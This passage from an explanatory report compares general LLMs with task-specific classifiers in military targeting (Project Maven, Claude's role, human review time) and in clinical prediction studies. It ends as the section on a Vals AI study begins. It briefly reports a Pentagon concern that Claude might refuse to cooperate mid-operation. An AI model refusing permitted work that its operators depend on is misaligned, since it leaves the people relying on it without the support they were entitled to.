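Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

Anthropic is also an interested party. It makes money from the analysis it considers safe enough, and Amodei's statement gives no error rate for either use, so outsiders can't check whether his limits are in the right place. The company has lost military business by holding to them, which suggests he is sincere about reliability but doesn't show that he is right. OpenAI, which has taken on some of Anthropic's former role, has published similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its contracts rule out directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". The second limit excludes less if a decision no longer counts as automated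 once someone clicks to approve it.

Rabanser and colleagues, who have no product to sell, recommend that the reliability required of an AI agent should rise with its autonomy. Coding assistants are widely used although they are far from perfect, and programmers review their work before using it. When a customer-service chatbot issues a refund by itself, nobody is there to catch a mistake. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

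Applying this recommendation requires an estimate of how many errors reviewers catch, as the earlier formula for errors that get past review implies. The tolerance for errors also has to fall as the harm grows, so a system for selecting targets may need to be more reliable, even with review, than an unsupervised chatbot that books meeting rooms.

### Dividing the work

Engineers can also limit an LLM's role by combining it with a classifier and giving each the tasks it is suited to. The classifier detects and scores, and the LLM retrieves related documents, summarises them and explains the case to a person.

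Under this arrangement, the missile-site detector described earlier would search the satellite images and produce its 354 candidate sites. For each site, the LLM would look up older images and intelligence reports and write a short summary with links to the documents. Ordinary software would copy the detector's score onto the analyst's screen, so the LLM couldn't misquote it. The LLM also couldn't change a score or remove an alarm. A hospital could do the same with a sepsis model, using the LLM to collect the relevant notes for each patient whose score is above the threshold.

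The main advantage is that engineers can still test the detector in the usual way, since its inputs and labels haven't changed. But the LLM can't catch what the detector misses, because it runs only after an alarm. Its explanation also doesn't show why the detector raised the alarm, because the LLM receives the detector's output, such as "missile site, 0.93", but not the calculation behind it. The LLM can point out a fence and an access road, but these may have played no part in the score. If the alarm is false, the LLM may still write a persuasive account of a missile site that isn't there.

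Developers will be tempted to let the LLM dismiss obvious false alarms, making it a second classifier. Suppose it removed 90% of the detector's 338 false alarms and wrongly removed 5% of the 16 real sites. About 34 false alarms and 15 real sites would remain, and precision would rise from 4.5% to about 31%. Cannaday and colleagues' additional detectors did about as well without losing a site. An LLM used this way would need its own recall test and would have to beat those detectors.

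Maven combines both kinds of system but doesn't divide the work this way. Its vision models find objects, while Claude has helped to summarise information and rank targets. A ranking affects what a commander attacks first.

### The line between support and autonomy

Khlaaf argues, in response to Anthropic, that decision support differs little from autonomy in practice because people tend to approve what the software recommends. Shoker and Dorsey make the related complaint that AI companies' "red line" against fully autonomous weapons sets a very low standard and draws attention away from the decision-support tools those companies are already helping to build. They note that some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to validate a target.

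Amodei doesn't address Khlaaf directly, but his statement implies an answer. He values the critical judgment of trained troops, and a person who can reject a recommendation is a safeguard that an autonomous weapon lacks. Decision support also includes much work that is far removed from any decision to fire, such as summarising a report that three other people will read. Commanders also choose how much time reviewers have, and an army that wants to keep decision support distinct from autonomy can hire more reviewers or attack fewer targets. At the roughly 1,000 targets a day that Shoker and Dorsey cite for the Iran campaign, 20 reviewers on twelve-hour shifts would have about 14 minutes for each target, while 84 reviewers could spend an hour on each.

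The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, that the company could not enforce them technically, and that it had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude. Anthropic could forbid strikes that no human had approved, but it couldn't tell whether an approval had taken an hour or two seconds. Its position is defensible for analysis that people have time to check, but for rapid target selection it depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch, which the company had no way to observe.

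### Where the camps disagree

Khlaaf expects a purpose-built model to be more accurate than a general one on a defined task. Advocates of wide adoption compare the general model with overworked staff, or with next year's release. Both could be right, because only Khlaaf is comparing the two kinds of system.

Khlaaf puts the most weight on determinism and considers its loss a defect in itself. Someone who uses an LLM to summarise reports may need only consistency, and Rabanser and colleagues would require more consistency where nobody reviews the result.

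The US government has also used unpredictability as an argument. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that this could lead to deaths. Refusal is a further kind of failure that comes with general models, since a vehicle classifier can't refuse an order. But the government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it is adopting several of those.

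Khlaaf thinks nobody can properly test a system that has no defined task. Some supporters of adoption, writing in War on the Rocks, believe that testing is possible but that the Pentagon lacks the staff and methods for it. Shoker and Dorsey would test the model with its operators and chain of command, at the speed at which they work, because a model that does well alone may do badly under pressure.

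All sides say they want people involved in lethal decisions, and Cooper has promised that humans will always make the final decision. But the sides disagree about how much human involvement achieves. Anthropic and the Pentagon both rely on it to make an imperfect model usable, while Khlaaf expects tired or hurried reviewers to approve most of what they see.

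## Which is more accurate in medicine?

Medicine has many public head-to-head tests, which Khlaaf's case lacks. Several use MIMIC, a series of databases of anonymised patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, to test an LLM and a traditional model on the same patients. A plausible hypothesis is that LLMs are less accurate than traditional models where a hospital has thousands of labelled cases recorded as numbers, and more accurate where the input is free text or labelled cases are scarce.

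### Prediction from tables of numbers

*REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 LLMs and six traditional methods on seven predictions about intensive-care patients. The data on each patient included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs, and 115 vital signs and laboratory results. The traditional models learned from 6,600 patients with known outcomes. The LLMs received a written summary of the same kind of data, with no labelled examples, and estimated the probability of each outcome. The table gives the AUROC for five of the seven predictions on the older of two MIMIC databases.

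| Outcome | Share of patients | Best traditional model | Best LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 27.0% | 0.909 (XGBoost) | 0.870 (Claude-3.7-Sonnet) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 13.6% | 0.733 (logistic regression) | 0.523 (Claude-3.5-Haiku) |
| Sepsis | 46.9% | 0.823 (random forest) | 0.689 (Qwen3-235b) |
| Stay of more than 14 days | 29.1% | 0.855 (logistic regression) | 0.712 (Gemini-2-Pro) |
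| Intensive care within 12 hours | 69.5% | 0.734 (support vector machine) | 0.646 (Gemini-2-Flash) |

On readmission, 13 of the 15 LLMs scored below 0.5, worse than chance. One possible reason is that many of the sickest patients die in hospital and so can't be readmitted. A model trained on outcomes would learn this, but an LLM that gives sicker patients a higher risk of readmission would rank patients in the wrong order.

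Gemini-2-Flash was the only LLM to beat every traditional model on any measure. It did so in predicting early admission to intensive care, as measured by AUPRC, which is roughly a model's precision averaged over all levels of recall. It scored 0.8540 and the random forest scored 0.8473, while guessing would score about 0.70. On the same task, it was well behind on AUROC.

Adding solved cases to the prompt raised one LLM's AUROC by 0.077, but no prompting method made an LLM outperform the traditional models on any outcome. Wang and colleagues ran the traditional models at their default settings, so tuning them might widen the gap. However, newer versions have since superseded all of these LLMs.

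Data from phones gave a similar result. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 24,778 samples from 215 students at Dartmouth College. Each model used a week of data on sleep, movement and phone use to forecast the severity of a student's anxiety and depression symptoms a week later, on a four-level scale. The best model scored 0.58 on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and counts the rare severe cases as heavily as the common normal ones. The LLMs (GPT-4.1 and three sizes of Qwen3) generally did worse than the traditional models and the newer neural networks.

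The best-performing model was a transformer, the type of neural network that LLMs are also built on, but the researchers had trained it only on the students' data. The type of network therefore can't explain why the LLMs performed worse, and the difference in training data is a likelier explanation.

### Why labelled tables favour traditional methods

In a hospital's decision tree, the questions might be whether a patient's blood lactate is above 4 and whether the patient is over 70. Training picks the questions and cut-offs that best separate the patients who died from those who lived. A new patient's predicted risk of death is the share of training patients with the same answers who died.

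This works well only with enough patients in each group. If a share $p$ of $n$ patients died, the standard error of that share, which measures how far it is likely to be off by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 80 of 400 patients in a group died, the estimated risk of death is 20%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. If 2 of 10 died, the estimate is still 20%, but the standard error is almost 13 points.

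Single decision trees are unreliable even with plenty of data. In Wang and colleagues' test, a single tree scored 0.702 at predicting death in hospital, below 14 of the 15 LLMs. A random forest, which averages many trees each trained on a different random sample of the patients, scored 0.894. Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost and CatBoost, adds trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Both methods suit tables of hospital data because they work with any unit of measurement, can ignore columns that don't help, and can use one cut-off for young patients and another for old ones.

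Trees are only part of the explanation. Logistic regression, which multiplies each column by a fixed weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability, had the highest AUROC on three of the seven outcomes. Like the forests, it was trained on thousands of patients' outcomes. An untuned LLM has learned from text that high lactate is dangerous, but not how many patients with a given combination of results died in this hospital.

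*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* gives much the same explanation, based on a study of intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain. The study gave the same inputs to a model trained on patient outcomes and to untuned LLMs. The LLMs ranked patients moderately well, but changing the prompt substantially changed which patients they classified as likely to die. The paper advises caution about reading an LLM's percentage as a clinical risk estimate unless the model has been tuned or calibrated for the task.

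### A newer model on cancer survival

These results may only show the limits of older LLMs. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, released in July 2026, on five types of cancer. The two sets of records cover about 25,000 patients in MSK-CHORD and about 91,000 from the Providence hospital network in the western United States and elsewhere. The researchers turned each patient's data into a short description and asked the LLM for the probability that the patient would still be alive at half-year intervals up to ten years. They compared the LLM's estimates with those of a random survival forest, a version of the random forest that predicts time until death, trained on 80% of the patients with the same type of cancer in the same set of records.

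The LLM's average error was often close to the forest's. For lung cancer in MSK-CHORD it was 2.35 years, against 2.16 for the forest. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD the LLM's error was even smaller, 5.52 years against 6.58. (Many patients were still alive at the end of the study, so the researchers had to estimate when they would die, which makes these errors less certain than they look.)

The LLM was worse at ranking patients by risk. The c-index, which has the same scale as AUROC, is the share of pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order of survival. The forest scored higher for every cancer in both sets of records, including prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, where it scored 0.82 and the LLM 0.75. The LLM might be adequate for a doctor who wants to know roughly how long such patients live, but a hospital deciding whom to treat first would need to rank them by risk.

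The LLM was also poorly calibrated. If a model's survival curves are right, about a tenth of patients should die while their own curve falls from 100% to 90%, another tenth while it falls from 90% to 80%, and so on. The LLM failed a statistical test of this for all five cancers in both sets of records. The forest passed six of the ten tests, but only one of the five on Providence records, so training on local outcomes doesn't guarantee calibration. (According to the paper's discussion, the LLM passed for two Providence cancers, but the results table shows that it failed both.) The LLM tended to predict deaths too early over longer periods. This may be partly because the prompt stopped at ten years, although some Providence patients had been followed for twenty.

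### When few labelled cases exist

For a rare disease or a new epidemic, a hospital may have only a few dozen cases to learn from. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, tested this situation with three sets of patient data: deaths from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer to lymph nodes, and the type of acute leukaemia. They trained conventional models on 10, 20 or 50 patients and included the same patients' data in the prompts of two LLMs, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model classified 400 other patients. All three datasets came out after the LLMs' training cutoffs, so the LLMs couldn't have memorised the answers.

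With fewer than 50 training patients, the LLMs did better on average than the conventional models. With only ten, they reached AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.94, depending on the dataset. Bigan and Dufour found that the advantage depended on context such as the names of the measurements. A random forest can learn what "lactic acid" means only from the patient data, and ten patients are too few for that, whereas an LLM has already learned it in training. Both researchers work for a start-up, TinyPred, and they call their results preliminary.

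*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, had partly similar results. It tested 15 LLMs against 11 conventional models and five older language models. In predicting deaths in hospital from MIMIC's tables of numbers, GPT-4o scored an AUROC of 0.860 with some examples in its prompt, compared with 0.800 for the best conventional model trained on ten labelled patients. The same conventional model scored 0.943 when trained on the full set of 8,750 patients.

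However, LLMs don't always do better when labels are scarce. Zhu and colleagues also used records of 485 Covid-19 patients from Tongji Hospital in China, on which CatBoost reached an AUROC of 0.994 after training on only ten patients. When a few blood results separate survivors from those who died almost perfectly, a conventional model can learn the pattern from a handful of cases, and an LLM's general knowledge adds little.

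### Clinical notes

A hospital that wants to predict outcomes from doctors' notes can fine-tune a BERT model, an older, smaller kind of language model often used to classify text. Zhu and colleagues compared several of these with untuned LLMs at predicting whether a patient would die before discharge, using notes from the first 24 hours of the hospital stay. DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.908 and GPT-5 had 0.898, compared with 0.880 for GatorTron, the best BERT-style model. The BERT-style models were fine-tuned on labelled data from 8,750 patients, and several had earlier been trained on notes from the same database.

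Zhu and colleagues conclude that LLMs now "decisively outperform" such models, but the evidence on this task is weaker than that suggests, because the test set had only 200 patients, 20 of whom died. With so few deaths, a gap of less than three points could easily be due to chance. The researchers also report an AUROC of 0.979 for identifying deaths from discharge summaries, but doctors write those summaries after the outcome. They removed words such as "deceased" but accept that the remaining text still contains clues, and that this tests how well a model classifies documents, not how well it predicts deaths.

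Readmission after discharge is a fairer test, since nobody knows the answer when the summary is written. GPT-5 scored 0.863 with the summary, ahead of a conventional neural network that was trained on the table of numbers and scored 0.825. With the table instead of the summary, GPT-5 scored only 0.657. The summary also contains information that the table lacks, such as a doctor's plan for follow-up, so the difference between GPT-5's two scores may not be due to format alone. With both the summary and the table, GPT-5 scored 0.738, which is lower than with the summary alone, so adding data to an LLM's prompt can make its predictions worse.

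Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, found that an LLM's advantage over task-specific machine learning can depend on the hospital. They tried to predict which emergency patients would have to be admitted within nine days of being sent home, which happened to about 1% of them. An LLM summarised each patient's notes and data, then estimated the risk. At Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an AUROC of 0.746 and CatBoost 0.723, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, GPT-5 mini scored 0.789 and logistic regression 0.799, and the difference was not significant.

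The CatBoost and logistic regression models in these comparisons had only the structured data, so the New York result may reflect the value of the notes more than the ability of LLMs. But when the researchers converted the notes into numbers and gave them to CatBoost too, its score in New York fell to 0.666. Either CatBoost couldn't use the notes well or the conversion was poor. About 24% of Gemini's summaries contained at least one clinical fact that the record didn't support.

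The two New York models often missed different patients. Among the 231 patients in a shared test set who had to be admitted, both models flagged 134, CatBoost alone flagged 38, the LLM alone flagged 30, and both missed 29. Counting a patient as flagged if either model flagged them would have found 202 of the 231, but with more false alarms than either model raised alone.

LLMs have their clearest lead in finding facts in medical records, where the alternative is often a keyword search. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 1,664 questions about the records of 183 people who had undergone screening, diagnosis or treatment for breast cancer. Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% correctly, although the records were mostly in Finnish. A rule-based program that matched strings of text answered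 45.4% correctly.

The baseline was weak, since the researchers didn't compare the LLMs with a model trained to extract these facts or with a doctor reading the same records. Accuracy also differed widely between questions, which the average doesn't show. On whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery, accuracy ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% depending on the LLM. Clinicians judged that about 48 of the best model's 1,664 answers (2.9%) contained clinically significant errors. When the researchers compressed Llama-3.1-70B to 8-bit numbers to save memory, its accuracy fell to 65.1%, so a hospital that installs a compressed version can't rely on the uncompressed model's published score.

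### What fine-tuning changes

Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, fine-tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on notes from MIMIC. They cut each patient's record at a random point and had another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write questions about what would happen next, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. Gemini then took the answers from the later notes. This produced 6,400 questions for training and 500 for testing.

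For each training question, the model produced four lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability $p$, and received a reward for each:

$$r = y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A prediction of 90% scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't, so a confident wrong prediction carries a large penalty. The researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added ones.

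| | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before tuning | 0.699 | 0.127 | 0.199 |
| gpt-oss-120b after tuning | 0.799 | 0.040 | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, untuned | 0.795 | 0.042 | 0.146 |
| Always predicting 24.8% | – | – | 0.200 |

Tuning reduced the calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, from about 13 percentage points to 4. Before tuning, the model's Brier score was almost the same as that of a program that gives every event a 24.8% chance. The model could rank the events by likelihood to some extent, but its probabilities were so inaccurate that they cancelled out the benefit.

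Without tuning, GPT-5 did about as well as the tuned model, and 500 questions are too few to show which is more accurate. A larger general model can apparently match a smaller one trained for the task. But Turtel and colleagues didn't test a traditional classifier, so their results don't show whether either LLM would beat one. They work for Lightning Rod Labs and used its software to train the smaller model. They used Gemini rather than doctors to determine the correct answers.

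*DeLLiriuM* compares traditional models with an LLM tuned to predict delirium, a state of acute confusion, from intensive-care records converted into text. On patients from the hospital system used for internal validation, the LLM's AUROC was 0.848, against 0.845 for the best model that used the structured data directly. On patients from outside databases, the LLM scored 0.825 and the best structured-data model 0.781. CatBoost, one of the structured-data models, fell from 0.841 to 0.772 between the two tests. This is a familiar problem for task-specific systems, and Epic's sepsis model also failed in new hospitals. The simple hypothesis wouldn't predict that an LLM would be more accurate on structured data.

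These wins are hard to count for either side, because a tuned LLM has learned from labelled examples of a defined task and so is partly task-specific. *DeLLiriuM* is closer to a classifier built on an LLM than to a chatbot that a doctor asks about delirium. Turtel and colleagues' model is more flexible, since it accepts new questions in plain language, but its score applies only to the kind of questions they tested. A hospital can't use either result to justify relying on an untuned LLM.

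Not every kind of tuning helps. Saukkoriipi and colleagues found that LLMs adapted to medicine or to Finnish had no consistent advantage over general ones, and Zhu and colleagues found that medical LLMs may be no better at prediction. In the phone study, putting a few examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning. Training on medical text teaches a model about medicine without giving it the outcome data it needs to predict risk.

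### Chest X-rays

Image classifiers are the closest medical equivalent of a system that detects launchers in satellite photographs. *CheXthought* (2026) tested a general model that accepts images, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on two public collections of chest X-rays. It correctly classified 76.3% of the normal X-rays but only 4.3% of those with disease, for an overall accuracy of 40.3%. A model trained on written reasoning about X-rays had an overall accuracy of 52.3% and correctly classified 49.0% of those with disease. Overall accuracy here is the average of the accuracies for the two groups, so a program that called every X-ray normal would have scored 50%.

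Training clearly helped the model find disease, but neither result is good enough for hospital use. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking is small by current standards, so its score is weak evidence of how the largest general models would perform. A program picked the findings out of each model's text, and it may have missed some correct answers that were worded unusually.

Radiologists are an unstable baseline because a model could be more accurate than one and less accurate than another on the same images. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three radiologists read 80 X-rays that all contained the finding in question. They found it in 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8% of cases, and their agreement was only modestly better than chance. The study also classified some AI systems as ignoring the image. Such a system can still score well if it can guess the answer from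 the wording of the question or from how common a disease is, so testers need to check how it scores without the image.

LLMs appear more accurate when they don't have to interpret the image alone. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) trained an LLM to find errors in written reports by comparing them with scores that served as image evidence. The LLM judged 98.5% of items correctly, compared with 80.5% for a set of fixed rules given the same reports and scores. It also found more of the errors and raised far fewer false alarms. This resembles the division of work in which a classifier scores the image and an LLM handles the text, although fixed rules are easier to beat than a trained classifier.

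### How equal the comparisons were

Few of these studies gave both sides the same information, and the differences don't all favour the same side.

| Study | Main LLMs | Source of inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 15, including GPT-4o and Claude-3.7-Sonnet | Only the rivals learned from 6,600 labelled patients |
| Zambrano Chaves and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Sol | Only the rival learned from local outcomes |
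| Zhu and colleagues, notes | GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 | Only the rivals learned from 8,750 labelled patients |
| Bigan and Dufour | GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B | Same patients, but only the LLMs could use the names of measurements |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini | Only the LLMs had the notes in the main comparison |
| Saukkoriipi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | The rival was a simple text search |

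Every LLM in the table except GPT-5.6-Sol dates from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the best current LLM would do. The cancer study is the best evidence that LLMs have remained weak on tabular data through several releases, since a much newer model still ranked patients less accurately than a forest in all ten comparisons.

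Comparing an untuned LLM with a random forest trained on labelled patients can be fair, even though the LLM is at a disadvantage without those labels. A hospital with 6,600 labelled patients can train a forest in minutes, so it should compare that forest with the LLM it would actually use. The comparison is less useful for judging how well LLMs could do after training on the same patients.

The hypothesis holds reasonably well for untuned LLMs. They were less accurate than trained models on large labelled tables, but usually more accurate with a few dozen patients or fewer. They did best with text, although their lead over trained models there was small or depended on the hospital. The hypothesis does not hold for all LLMs, because *DeLLiriuM* outperformed the structured-data models in new hospitals after task-specific training. For a risk score based on numbers, a hospital with thousands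 of past cases should start with a traditional model and use an LLM only if it performs better on the hospital's own patients.

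## Which is more accurate at identifying military targets?

Some medical studies compare how an LLM and a task-specific model assess the same patients. The public debate about military targeting relies instead on a few percentages, most of which describe task-specific systems, even when critics cite them as evidence against LLMs.

| Figure | What it describes | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| About 60%, later about 80% | Objects correctly identified in Maven's first drone-video trial, 2017 | Task-specific |
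| About 60%, against 84% for human analysts | Objects correctly identified by Maven, published in 2024 | Task-specific |
| Below 30% | Maven in difficult conditions | Task-specific |
| About 25%, at 90% stated confidence | An experimental Air Force missile recogniser, 2021 | Task-specific |
| 50% | Khlaaf's figure for generative AI, 2026 | No named test |
| 69% | Responses in which Claude Opus 5.5 marked a school as a military target, 2026 | LLM |

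### Maven's 60%

Project Maven has produced two accuracy figures of about 60%, seven years apart. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports the first, from a trial in the Middle East. A few days into the trial, software analysing video from a small ScanEagle drone correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. This rose to about 80% after just over a week and a handful of software updates.

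Critics now quote a 2024 Bloomberg figure for Maven's accuracy. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven made these identifications with computer-vision models that look for equipment such as aircraft and tanks. Shoker and Dorsey call LLMs "relative latecomers" to targeting, where the Pentagon has used machine vision since 2021. Claude became part of Maven only in late 2024, so the 60% figure doesn't measure Claude's accuracy.

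The 60% figure is weak evidence about the vision models too, because it could be their recall (Maven found 60 of every 100 tanks) or their precision (60 of every 100 of its labels were right). The published summary also omits how long Maven and the analysts had for each image, which makes them harder to compare.

Sources also disagree about where the worst result occurred. Air Force Times attributes the drop below 30% to adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Newswav's *We want to use it for everything* ties it to desert terrain like western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly, and also lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as problems. The DeepLearning.AI summary, however, states that Maven's training data emphasises deserts and that its success rate drops in other environments. These are all examples of distribution shift, but the last two accounts conflict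 on whether Maven works best or worst in deserts.

Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, similarly told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives, where targets are not camouflaged. His company makes semi-autonomous drones, so he has no obvious reason to understate what the technology can do.

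### The Air Force's missile recogniser

The 25% figure comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. Defense One's 2021 article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his account of a recent test. The program first used data from a sensor with an angled view of a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

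The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at the same time. From an oblique angle, a missile on its launcher shows a nose, fins and a row of wheels. From overhead, it may be little more than a long thin shape, much like a pipe or a fuel tanker. Training a network only on oblique views doesn't require it to learn the features that would help it recognize missiles from overhead. Simpson's account doesn't separate the effects of the three changes, so we can't tell which hurt performance most.

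Khlaaf told PBS that the Air Force had thought the model was 90% accurate, but Simpson described the 90% as the confidence the program reported in its answers. He didn't say that anyone had measured 90% accuracy with the new sensor. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm and still wanted the Air Force to pursue automatic target detection.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, has described this weakness as brittleness. It occurs when too many of the training images come from one sensor or vantage point. Better training data is harder to get for armed forces than for developers of driverless cars, who can send out more cars to photograph more pedestrians. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, and they can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles, so researchers increasingly generate artificial images from real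 ones. A general model might have an advantage here, because its training data may include photographs of missiles at parades and in the news, taken from many angles. But Simpson didn't mention a general model in the test, so the test isn't evidence either way.

### The 50% for generative AI

Apart from the recent school tests, the only percentage critics apply directly to LLMs is the unsourced 50% in Khlaaf's written statement.

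Khlaaf gave the same number in her interview with PBS. She first said that Maven's accuracy was as low as 30% in some situations, citing an investigation from two years earlier, and then that the average for "these models" was as low as 50%. In context, "these models" most naturally means Maven's, and the investigation was probably Bloomberg's, which reported on vision models. She may therefore have applied a number for image classifiers to LLMs, though she may have another source that she hasn't named.

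She also compared 50% accuracy to flipping a coin, but that comparison holds only for a yes/no question with equally common answers. A program guessing among ten types of vehicle would be right 10% of the time, and one guessing the locations of 16 missile sites in 90,000 square kilometres would almost never be right. An accuracy of 50% may therefore be far too low for targeting but still much better than guessing.

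### What Claude does inside Maven

Maven supported most of the process leading to a strike before it had an LLM. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study from CSET at Georgetown University, describes soldiers using Maven in exercises that covered finding possible targets, filtering them down to lawful ones, ranking them, assigning them to firing units and attacking them. Computer vision helped soldiers identify and choose targets, and other software passed each request up the chain of command for approval.

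*Measuring the Machines that Kill*, by Ben Van Roo, gives the most detailed public description of Claude's place in this process. Van Roo worked on projects connected with Maven from 2018 to 2020 and now runs a company that sells AI software to the Pentagon, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He uses only public sources. According to him, Maven's vision models had trained on at least four million labelled military objects, and smaller language models already picked out names and places from reports. He says Claude was added mainly so that people could ask questions in ordinary language and get information out of unstructured documents.

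The LLM connects through two parts of Palantir's software. One is a chat window where an analyst can ask what the military knows about a facility. The other lets developers build automatic functions that use the LLM to read Maven's data and write results back into it. Separate systems detect objects in images, process radar, match weapons to targets and calculate how to fire.

Van Roo thinks that Claude almost certainly didn't prioritise targets either, but Air Force Times reports that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance, and Shoker and Dorsey write that LLMs identified and prioritised targets in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Some of the disagreement may be over the word "identify", since an LLM can "identify" a radar station by reading a report that mentions one, without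 analysing any image. The disagreement about ranking is substantive. Palantir's software makes it technically possible for an LLM to rank targets, but no public document settles whether Maven's operators used it that way.

If Claude mostly processed text, testing it on images would miss its most likely errors. The mistranslated Arabic intercept reported by the Associated Press put people on an Israeli target list even though no camera had misidentified them. An army that wants to know how accurately its LLM identifies targets would also have to test the translations and summaries.

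The military may no longer use Anthropic's models for this work. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg story from November 2026, cites a BBC report that the military has removed them from defence platforms, except for some intelligence uses. OpenAI, Google and xAI have since agreed to supply models for classified work.

### Trained detectors and general models on the same images

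A detector has to say what an object is and where it is. Testers usually judge the second part by comparing the box that the detector draws with a box that a person has drawn around the same object, using a measure called intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one box covers}}$$

Suppose a tank fills a square of 10 by 10 pixels in a satellite image. A box of the right size that is three pixels too far to the left shares 70 pixels with the true box, and together they cover 130, so the IoU is 70/130, or 0.54. If the box is four pixels off, the IoU falls to 60/140, or 0.43. Many tests require an IoU of at least 0.5, so the first box would count as correct and the second as both a missed tank and a false alarm, even though an analyst would find the tank with either.

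Testers then average the detector's precision over every level of recall, and average the results over the types of object to get the mean average precision. Van Roo gives a mean average precision of 72 to 85% for YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, on collections of military images taken from the air or from space. Maven's 60% is not a mean average precision, so it can't be compared with that range.

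General models do poorly on this kind of test because they tend to be better at describing an image than at measuring it. Van Roo cites the research firm AIMultiple, which tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, and judged it "not yet suitable for practical object detection". He estimates that the Claude models of early 2026 were within 7 or 8% of dedicated detectors on the easier task of deciding whether an image contains a military object at all.

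That estimate is weak. Van Roo writes that there were no direct tests of Claude on military targeting tasks, so he started from GPT-4o's published results and raised them to reflect Claude's lead on other tests, including reasoning tests. Skill at reasoning problems doesn't necessarily help a model distinguish a launcher from a lorry when each is a few pixels long. The estimate could also be too low for models released since.

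The difference in speed is much larger and less open to dispute. According to Van Roo, YOLO can process more than 80 images a second, while an LLM takes seconds for each one. Cannaday and colleagues' search for missile sites in China covered 19.7 million image squares. At 80 a second, one detector would finish in just under three days. An LLM that took three seconds per square would need almost two years. An army could run hundreds of copies of the LLM at once, but that would be expensive, and a small program can already do the job.

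An LLM's speed matters less once a detector has narrowed the search. At the same three seconds per site, it could examine the 354 candidate sites from the Chinese search in about 18 minutes. Whether it would remove more false alarms than Cannaday and colleagues' additional detectors is a question of accuracy, not speed.

Van Roo also estimates how much an LLM improves accuracy at each stage of targeting. He puts the total gain at 5 to 8% at best. He expects the largest gain, 5 to 10 percentage points, in filtering out unlawful targets, where people must compare rules of engagement, legal opinions and reports about civilians, most of which are text. He warns that errors are also most lethal at this stage. He expects a gain of only one or two points in locating targets and none in assigning weapons.

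Van Roo calls these values illustrative, and at least one seems to overstate the older software's accuracy. He assumes that before Maven had an LLM, it correctly identified things of interest 80 to 85% of the time, well above the 60% reported for its vision models. His figure also covers names and places in text, which may explain part of the gap. His informed guesses still resemble the pattern measured in medicine, where LLMs did best with written notes and trained models did best with large labelled datasets.

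### The Vals study

In November 2026, Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published tests in which general models chose military targets in images. It tested 14 models from eight companies, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*.

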